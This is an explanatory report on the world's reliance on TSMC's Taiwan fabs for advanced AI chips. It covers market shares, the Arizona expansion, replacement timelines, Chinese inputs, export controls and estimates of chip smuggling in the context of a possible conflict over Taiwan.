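# Taiwan's Chip Fabs as a Military Lever: Dependence on TSMC, the Balance of AI Computing Power, and a War over Taiwan

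## Who makes the most advanced chips, and the dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. It is the largest foundry in the world and makes nearly all the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its advanced factories are on Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. A war over the island could stop those factories, which would harm both the United States and China because companies in both countries depend on chips from Taiwan.

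Some strategists think this dependence protects Taiwan from war, an idea known as the "silicon shield", while others think it gives Beijing another reason to attack. AI has intensified the debate because these factories now largely determine how fast anyone can add computing power. Judging these claims requires knowing how chips are made, how much of the work happens in Taiwan, and what Beijing, Taipei and Washington have each committed to.

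### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell generation of processors but owns no fabs, the industry's word for chip factories. Its engineers use specialised design software, and *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes leading-edge design as impossible without the latest versions. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for this software, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain.

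Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, which manufactures it on a process node. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, labelled in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer measures a length on the chip. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge and are used for AI processors and the best phone chips. In late 2026 the leading edge is 3 nm and 2 nm. The slightly older 4 nm and 5 nm nodes are still used heavily for AI chips. Blackwell, for example, is made on a 4 nm process, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Mature nodes, 28 nm and above, are used for the chips in cars, appliances and most weapons.

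Fabrication starts from a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Over about three months, TSMC repeatedly coats it, prints patterns on it, etches it and cleans it. Five firms supply 90 percent of the world's wafers, according to Akimitsu. The two largest are Japanese, and Japanese companies are also strong in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, to make chips at 5 nm and below. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), writing for Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, counted as many as 300 different inputs to fabrication and more than 50 classes of equipment.

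A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Only three companies make HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is an American company that produces part of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version for AI chips, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a shared layer of very fine wiring. Demand for this step has also exceeded supply. Zeng (2026) reported in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month and that some of the excess orders were going to ASE, another Taiwanese company.

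Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the packaged units on boards and build the boards into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. The servers go to data centres, more of which are in the United States than in any other country.

Those data centres provide compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Processors differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a processor introduced in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put world capacity at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an estimate based on chip companies' revenues and analysts' reports. The stock is the compute already installed, and the flow is what new chips add each year. Stanford HAI's quarterly series implies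 that roughly 10 million of the 17.1 million were added during 2025. Losing TSMC would cut the flow at once, but the stock outside Taiwan would keep running.

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines about 10,000. The most concentrated steps are therefore well upstream of the AI companies that get most of the public attention. Akimitsu also notes that when the price of an input rises by 1 percent, the cost of the product rises by 1 percent times that input's share of the cost. Even a steep rise in the price of a cheap ingredient such as the metal gallium hardly matters, but if the ingredient is missing, nobody can make the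 product at any price. Fabrication is a much bigger part of a processor's cost than gallium is, but buyers' worry about Taiwan is likewise that they would be unable to get chips at all.

### How large TSMC's share is

TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) put the share at over 90 percent in April. There are exceptions. Samsung has won orders for the Groq 3 LPU, one of Nvidia's newer AI chips, as Zeng notes, and Huawei has its processors made in China. TSMC also held about 90 percent of CoWoS packaging in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Akimitsu uses. CoWoS is TSMC's own product, so that figure applies to the packaging AI chips need and should not be read as a share of all advanced packaging.

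Newspapers most often quote TSMC's share of foundry revenue. Counterpoint Research put it at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6 percent and China's SMIC at 5. TrendForce put it at 72.5 percent for the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover every node, old and new, and leave out chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Zeng uses a wider market that includes such companies (except memory makers), packaging firms and makers of photomasks, the stencils for printing chips. TSMC's expected share of that market for 2026 is 44 percent. The Yole Group, a French research firm, put TSMC's share of all semiconductor manufacturing at about 32 percent in 2025. These figures are all correct for the markets they cover, but they don't measure TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

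People usually put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity at "about 90 percent". The figure comes from Varas and colleagues, who gave Taiwan 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm and South Korea the other 8. Statista dates the underlying data to 2019, when such chips made up 2 percent of world chip capacity. On so small a base, a few new production lines can change the shares a lot. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), an update from the same two organisations, used data from three years later and found 69 percent in Taiwan and 31 percent in South Korea. Akimitsu's paper, from August 2026, still lists the old figure among market figures for 2025, citing a source from 2021.

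The cut-off for "advanced" matters as much as the year. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports TrendForce estimates for two other definitions, and the OECD counts monthly wafer capacity for all logic below 20 nm.

| What counts as advanced | Date of data | Taiwan | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% | South Korea 8% | Varas and colleagues |
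| Logic below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | South Korea 31% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 16/14 nm and below | Undated | 68% | United States 12% | van Gerven |
| Processes that use EUV | Undated | 80% | Not given | van Gerven |
| Logic below 20 nm, wafers a month | September 2025 | 1.55 million | United States 0.84 million | OECD |

By the OECD's count, Taiwan's lead over the United States is less than two to one. A 20 nm limit includes Intel's American fabs. A 10 nm limit excluded them in 2022, partly because of naming. Intel had rebranded an improved 10 nm process as "Intel 7", but the analysts still classed it as 10 nm, as Tom's Hardware points out.

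A company's or country's share of capacity can also differ from its share of output. According to the WTO, TSMC made well over 85 percent of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, when Taiwan held 69 percent of the capacity below 10 nm. The gap may exist because Samsung used less of its capacity or produced fewer working chips, but a stricter definition of "most advanced" could explain it just as well. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung beat TSMC to the newest node, with 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's were still two quarters away.

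Politicians have cited higher shares than analysts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that Taiwan produced 99 percent of high-performance chips, and in January 2026 that it made 97 percent of high-end ones, which World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* describes as slightly above industry estimates. Cambou (2026), in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry*, argues instead that loose definitions of "advanced" often understate TSMC's dominance at the leading edge. "About 90 percent" seems a fair estimate for the output of the logic chips that AI requires, which is how Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* used it in 2026, but it is probably too high as a share of all capacity below 10 nm.

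### Where the fabs stand, and why their output is hard to move

TSMC has its headquarters and oldest fabs in Hsinchu, south-west of Taipei, and more fabs in Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung. The Tainan fabs make most of its 5 nm and 3 nm chips, while those in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung make its 2 nm chips. It also has packaging plants in several of the same districts and in Miaoli, between Hsinchu and Taichung. All of these places are on the western side of Taiwan, facing the Chinese coast across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. TSMC also has fabs in Japan, China and Arizona, but of these, only the Arizona site so far makes the kind of chips AI uses.

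Money alone does not reproduce such a cluster. A new fab can take more than five years to start operating, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, and it needs machines from many suppliers, some of which have no competitor. Process knowledge is even harder to buy. Samsung owns EUV machines and has run leading-edge fabs for years, yet its foundry share slipped again in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research thinks that to win advanced orders, Samsung needs to raise the yield (the fraction of chips on a wafer that work) of its 2 nm process. If Samsung struggles with that, a newcomer with the same equipment would presumably struggle more.

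TSMC employed more than 91,000 people in 2025, most of them in Taiwan, and its suppliers have set up nearby. ASML opened a training centre on the island for operators of its EUV machines, and the American firm Entegris built a $500 million chemicals plant in Kaohsiung. The Stimson Center expects that the United States would need decades to develop comparable advantages. That estimate refers to the whole cluster and its workforce, not to a single fab. But the fabs in Taiwan still depend on steady deliveries from overseas. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that producers of the most delicate materials, including EUV photoresist, hesitate to build plants far from their main bases because they fear leaks of know-how and a loss of quality.

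### The dispute over the island

In 1949 the government of the Republic of China lost a civil war to the Communists and withdrew to Taiwan, which it still governs under that name. The People's Republic, founded in Beijing the same year, has never ruled the island but regards it as a province of China. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification but will use force if necessary (Fortune, 2022). A Chinese law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out. Taiwan has since become a democracy. President Lai Ching-te's government holds that neither state is subordinate to the other and that Taiwan does not need to declare independence because it is already sovereign. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants closer ties with Beijing but does not accept its rule.

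The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it, and opposes any change by force. The Taiwan Relations Act of the same year provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan and requires Washington to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not oblige the United States to fight. Successive presidents have mostly left open whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity, which is supposed to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from provoking an attack. President Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials insisted that policy had not changed. Donald Trump declined to answer when a reporter asked him about it in February 2025.

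### Four forms of conflict

China could use force or pressure against Taiwan in several ways, with very different effects on the chip factories. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would control traffic to the island and present this as law enforcement, for instance by requiring ships to undergo customs inspections. Beijing could let some cargoes through and turn others back, and tighten or relax the rules from week to week. In a blockade, China's military would close Taiwan's ports and airspace. The fabs would remain undamaged, but they could not ship finished chips or receive the fuel, chemicals and spare parts they need.

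China could launch missile strikes on Taiwan without landing troops. The strikes might target air bases, ports, power stations, or the fabs themselves, and a fab that isn't hit may still stop working if it loses electricity or clean water. China could combine strikes with a blockade or use them to prepare for an invasion. Only an invasion, in which troops would cross the strait by sea and air to seize and hold the island, could give China physical control of the fabs.

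## What the United States depends on Taiwan for, and how fast it could replace it

American companies rely on Taiwan to fabricate their best chips, package them, and develop the next manufacturing processes. Losing access to the island would interrupt all three at once, but some would take longer to replace than others. Packaging seems easiest to rebuild elsewhere, and TSMC's research organisation hardest.

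### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made chips in volume on N4, a 4 nm process, since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first Phoenix-made wafer of Blackwell, its 4 nm AI chip. The fab cannot yet make the next generation of AI chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 need a 3 nm process, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. AI companies also share the fab with other buyers, including Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for phones, tablets and watches, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

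Four more fabs are at various stages. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported when TSMC would start moving in machines, and GeekRadar gives most of the production targets.

| Arizona fab | Process | Latest reported stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in | Second half of 2027 |
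| Third | 2 nm and A16 (2 nm transistors with power supplied from the back of the chip) | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | No date |

The production date for the second fab has been pushed back and then brought forward. The plan in 2022 was for 3 nm production by 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. NIST, the US standards agency, later gave the date as 2028. In January 2026, TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027, according to SemiWiki, and then to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October results call. TSMC finished the building in 2025. It needs the two years between then and production to install machines, get the line to produce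 working chips consistently, and let customers test their designs on it.

TSMC publishes little about production volume in Arizona. Under the 2022 plan, the first fab would make about 30,000 wafers a month and the first two together 50,000. TSMC now promises "tens of thousands" a month from the whole site. Revenue gives a better sense of how much of TSMC's production Arizona does not cover. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm chips brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue and 2 nm chips another 8 percent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). All of TSMC's volume production on those two nodes is in Taiwan, so losing the island at the end of 2026 would eliminate the production behind that 41 percent, along with most of the 4 nm and 5 nm output.

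Arizona's share should grow. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and below would eventually be there, under a plan then worth $165 billion and now worth $265 billion. But TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six in the rest of the world. The newest processes also reach Arizona late. TSMC started 3 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before its target for Arizona. It started 2 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, which implies a delay of about four years for Arizona.

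### Samsung and Intel as substitutes

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, only Samsung and Intel would have processes close to TSMC's. Both had 2 nm-class devices on the market before TSMC did, so they struggle more with making chips cheaply and in volume for outside customers than with reaching a new node.

Samsung has more experience as a foundry. It makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, and in 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from the fab Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas. According to Counterpoint Research, Samsung's 2 nm yield has held back other advanced orders. Most of its advanced capacity is in South Korea, which a wider war could also reach.

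Intel runs its most advanced manufacturing process, 18A, in Arizona and uses it mainly for its own processors. Intel's finance chief said in October 2025 that 18A yields were adequate for supply but not yet good enough for normal profit margins. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia then agreed to invest $5 billion. Neither investment committed Nvidia to having Intel make its AI processors.

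Moving a chip to another foundry means redoing much of its physical design, because each foundry has its own rules for how transistors and wiring may be laid out. Engineers then have to make test chips and correct the faults. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that choosing a process, learning to use it and preparing capacity takes about five years.

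Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and five years is probably an overestimate for a company that prepares early. Tesla said in 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make its AI5 chip, but it chose to pay for two versions in advance. A company with only a TSMC version when the fabs stop would begin the work at the same time as all its competitors and ask the same two foundries for help.

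Elon Musk's companies have also started a chipmaking project, Terafab. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC operated the fab. If the talks succeed, Terafab would add American capacity but not a supplier independent of TSMC.

### Packaging

An AI processor die made in Phoenix must still be packaged together with its memory before it can be used. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and its December announcement gave no opening date. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion plant nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Until one of these plants opens, AI dies from Phoenix have to be packaged abroad, mostly in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore also stop much of Arizona's AI chip output, even though the fab would be untouched. Phone chips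 and ordinary server processors can often use simpler packages that other countries already produce.

The main alternative to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges set into the package instead of one large shared layer. Intel has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Asked in July about a newer version, EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it because TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. That was more pessimistic than the "tight but easing" description CNAS had cited two months earlier.

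Still, packaging capacity has grown faster than wafer capacity. According to CNAS, packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply in 2023, but TSMC then expanded CoWoS so much that wafers and memory became the bigger limits. Packaging also costs less. TSMC is spending 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget on advanced fabrication and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, photomasks and other items combined. A determined programme could probably replace a large part of Taiwan's packaging within two or three years if the machines and trained staff were available and designers adapted their chips to the new packages.

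### Research and engineers

TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and then copies them to its fabs abroad. Its next full generation, A14, is due to enter volume production in Taiwan in 2028. According to TSMC, developing such a process, building the capacity and reaching full output now takes five to seven years. Much of the work on chips for the early 2030s is therefore already under way in Taiwan.

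If Taiwan were cut off, the Phoenix fabs could presumably keep running the processes already installed there, though they would be short of specialists and some spare parts. They would have trouble moving to the next node. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, but its first three fabs there will employ about 6,000 people in total, compared with more than 91,000 across the company.

The United States would still have access to process research without TSMC, because Intel develops its processes in Oregon. But Intel and Samsung have not matched TSMC's record of getting high yields from new processes for many different customers. That skill is spread across thousands of engineers and many suppliers, and it improves with production volume. Even if every key engineer reached the United States safely, they would need fabs to work in.

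### Policies that move fabs, and policies that keep them

Washington first used subsidies. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) described a $52 billion bill then before Congress, with about $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. The bill became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the government later awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Phoenix. That is a small part of the project's $265 billion, so subsidy alone does not explain it. Customers also wanted American production, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs.

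In the trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. The agreement also ties relief from chip tariffs to construction in the United States. While a company is building a fab there, it may import chips from Taiwan equal to up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special duty on semiconductors.

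The administration wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwanese officials called it "impossible" to move 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity to the United States, which would be a far larger change. The American goal is also doubtful, since on the current schedule only the first two of TSMC's Phoenix fabs will be in volume production by then. Intel and Samsung would have to supply much of the rest.

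Taiwan's government wants the newest processes to stay on the island. It long applied a rule known as "N-1", under which a company's fabs abroad had to be at least one generation behind its best process at home. In late 2025 officials described a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires two generations. How much this restricts TSMC's Arizona fabs depends on whether A16 counts as a generation of its own. On a strict reading it doesn't, so A14 is the next generation after 2 nm, and 2 nm would be kept out of Arizona even after A14 enters production. If A16 does count, 2 nm would then be two generations behind and could be made there. So far TSMC's own timetable has kept Arizona further behind than the old rule required.

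Chips also cost less to make in Taiwan. TSMC expects its newer overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. It can afford this while its margin is about 66 percent, and the shortage of chips gives it a reason to build wherever it can. In October Wei confirmed that a team was assessing sites in Texas.

### A market with no spare capacity

Replacing Taiwan's production is harder because the industry has no idle fabs of the kind needed. CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip production was now a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power. In 2024 and 2025 the usual limit had been electricity for data centres. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 percent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance. Customers had booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and its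 fourth Arizona fab was fully booked before construction began.

The shortage stems from decisions made in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity than in 2022 because they remembered the glut after the pandemic and doubted that AI demand would last. CNAS uses its analysis to argue against selling AI chips to China, and a shortage strengthens that argument. But its evidence comes mostly from chip companies and their customers, and later statements are consistent with it. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

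When advanced wafers were scarce, AI companies used to get more by outbidding phone makers. They would do so again in an emergency, and governments might order phone makers' wafers diverted to them, but there are now fewer of those wafers to take. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, while smartphones brought in only 21 percent. Taking every phone wafer from the surviving fabs would help, but those fabs would be mostly Samsung's and Intel's, and the AI chip designs would not be ready for production there.

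Memory would limit the recovery too. The big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still have their South Korean plants, but a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

### How long replacement would take

Published estimates range from under two years to seven years, mainly because they refer to different things.

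| What has to be replaced | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One fab, from the start of construction | Two to four years, sometimes longer | CNAS |
| One fab, until it operates | Can exceed five years | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| All of Taiwan's foundry capacity | At least three years and $350 billion | Varas and colleagues |
| A chip designer's foundry | About five years | TSMC |
| A process generation, from development to high volume | Five to seven years | TSMC |

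The often-cited estimate that rivals could catch up with TSMC in about 20 months is plausible for technology but not for output. Samsung and Intel already sell 2 nm-class chips, and 20 months of work might bring their yields close to TSMC's. But Samsung had only 6 percent of the foundry market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with TSMC's 75 percent, so its foundry revenue would have to grow about twelvefold to match TSMC's. The gap in physical capacity is smaller, since South Korea had 31 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2022, but closing it would still require new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, which take years to build.

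The estimates for a single fab can be checked against TSMC's fabs in Phoenix. TSMC announced the first in 2020, started building it in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. It announced the second as a 3 nm fab in 2022 and now expects volume production in 2027. Both timelines are four to five years from announcement to volume production, even though TSMC has more experience than any other company and had help from its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers.

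The estimate from Varas and colleagues is a minimum calculated in 2021, and it covers all of Taiwan's foundry industry, including older nodes. It in effect assumes that many fabs are built at the same time and that suppliers can equip them all. But ASML is the only source of EUV machines, and every chipmaker would be ordering from it at once. The $350 billion also looks low now that TSMC expects to spend $265 billion in Arizona alone.

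In an emergency, governments could speed up the replacement by waiving permits, paying for night shifts and directing machines to the most useful sites. Buildings already standing would save the most time, so much would depend on how far the Phoenix site had progressed when the supply stopped. If that happened today, Arizona would have one fab producing and no CoWoS packaging. In 2030 it would have perhaps three fabs producing and some packaging beside them.

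If Taiwan's chip supply were lost at the end of 2026, a reasonable guess is that American buyers would get only a small part of their present supply of new AI processors for about two years. Supply would improve as fabs now under construction opened, and would return to its former level after five years or more, by which time demand would have grown. Chips already installed would keep working, and their importance would depend on how the world's computing power is divided between the United States and China.

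### Chinese inputs to American fabs

Moving fabrication to Arizona leaves China in the supply chain. In *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a study for AEI, a Washington think tank, the historian Chris Miller and the gas specialist Carl Jackson write that a specialty gas and chemical industry worth roughly $5 billion supports a chip industry worth $1 trillion. Production of the gases that leading-edge fabs need is heavily concentrated, and Miller and Jackson consider American self-sufficiency unrealistic.

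Jackson said in ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* that a fab uses about 60 process chemicals. Some deposit material on the wafer, some etch it away, and others change its electrical properties. Together they make up around 10 percent of the cost of a chip, but a fab cannot run if any one is missing. Fabs also keep little in stock. Hydrofluoric acid, for instance, is so dangerous that a fab may store only about a month's supply.

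China is strongest in chemicals that contain fluorine. It controls about 70 percent of the world's fluorspar, the mineral they are made from. One Chinese producer can make 55,000 tonnes a year of nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used to clean the inside of chipmaking machines, while China needs about 8,000 tonnes. Jackson thinks the CHIPS Act paid for fabs but neglected the chemicals they need, so the new American fabs will import almost all of these.

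How quickly a Chinese embargo would stop a fab is less certain. Jackson said that Taiwan's fabs are "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains and would shut down without Chinese nitrogen trifluoride, but in the same interview he said that a typical fab buys from every region except, probably, China. Both statements can be true only if non-Chinese suppliers depend on Chinese raw materials, which is likely given the figures for fluorspar. Past disruptions also did less damage than many people feared. Chip production hardly suffered when the war in Ukraine cut neon supplies in 2022, or when an explosion closed a Japanese nitrogen trifluoride plant in 2024. In those cases, though, other suppliers were willing to fill the gap, and an embargo by the largest supplier would be harder to get around.

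American chipmakers also depend on China, where more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials they buy originates, according to a report covered by Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. That share understates China's leverage, because even cheap parts can be indispensable. China has some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. The Japan Times (2025) reported that equipment from ASML and the American firm Applied Materials depends on rare earths for its precise lasers and magnets. Beijing announced strict export controls on these materials in October 2025 and suspended them weeks later after an agreement with Washington.

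In a war over Taiwan, China would probably cut off all of these exports to the United States. American fabs would then lose some of their inputs just when the country was trying to expand chip production, and most of the replacement times above don't account for this. AEI recommends approving second suppliers in advance, building mineral reserves and investing in selected plants. Approving a second supplier of a common gas is fairly quick, as the Japanese explosion showed. Developing new sources of minerals takes much longer. Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for about 15 years.

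## What China depends on Taiwan for, and what it can make itself

American export controls stop TSMC from making AI processors for Chinese companies, but China still depends on Taiwanese chips. Chinese factories put them into phones and computers, and Chinese AI companies do much of their work on Nvidia processors made by TSMC. The companies bought some of these processors legally, got others from smugglers, and rent more in data centres abroad. China also makes its own AI processors, but it uses older manufacturing processes and doesn't have enough memory chips to go with the processors.

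### What still comes from TSMC

The controls cover a small part of the chip trade, mainly AI processors, HBM and the machines for making advanced chips. Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, and TSMC makes the best of these. Apple's iPhones, many of which Foxconn assembles in China, also contain TSMC chips. China's fabs are strong in mature nodes and could replace many of the older chips in its exports, but they couldn't supply the newest phone processors in quantity. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supply.

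China has relied mostly on foreign processors for AI. Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million to China in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That year Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B.

Many of Huawei's processors also began in Taiwan. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor) in 2023 and 2024, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Huawei's sales up to March 2026 at 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 907,000 newer 910Cs, with two. Those processors contain about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them. SMIC, China's largest foundry,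 probably made some, but most of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 seems to have come from Taiwan, directly or indirectly.

### Export controls and the stalled H200 sales

In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, the best chip Nvidia could then sell in China. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

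On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. A new rule followed on 13 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). McGuire calculated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

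Sales on that scale did not follow, and the main obstacle seems to have been Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, still treats withdrawing the H200 licences as a future option for Washington, and describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. McGuire had read the refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, and a better offer did come. That explanation fits the H200 less well, unless Beijing is holding out for Blackwell. Supply may also have limited sales, since the H200 needs HBM and TSMC packaging that Nvidia could use for newer products. Some supporters of sales, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, want China to remain dependent on TSMC's chips, which Beijing is trying to avoid.

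Washington then turned to computing power that Chinese companies rent. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

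The same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. A foundry such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule limits the ways to show otherwise.

Taiwan has its own controls. In June 2025 its government put Huawei and SMIC on a list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to send them controlled goods. It also keeps the best processes out of TSMC's fabs in mainland China, where the most advanced line makes 16 nm chips.

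Rhodium Group modelled two directions for American policy. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that routes Chinese rentals through big American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times, or 3 if China expands chip production successfully |
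| Strict enforcement on rentals and smuggling, and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times, or 5 if China expands chip production successfully |

Rhodium considers a mixed outcome between the two most likely. Under strict enforcement, the gap doubles from 6 times to 12 times, which suggests that foreign chips would otherwise supply much of the computing power Chinese companies use. By 2030, China's own production matters more than enforcement.

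### Smuggled and rented processors

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from smuggled chips sold in China.

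To estimate smuggling from the supply side, the analysts added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on towards China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspection of its sites found only about 86,000. The analysts lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. The median estimate from this method was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

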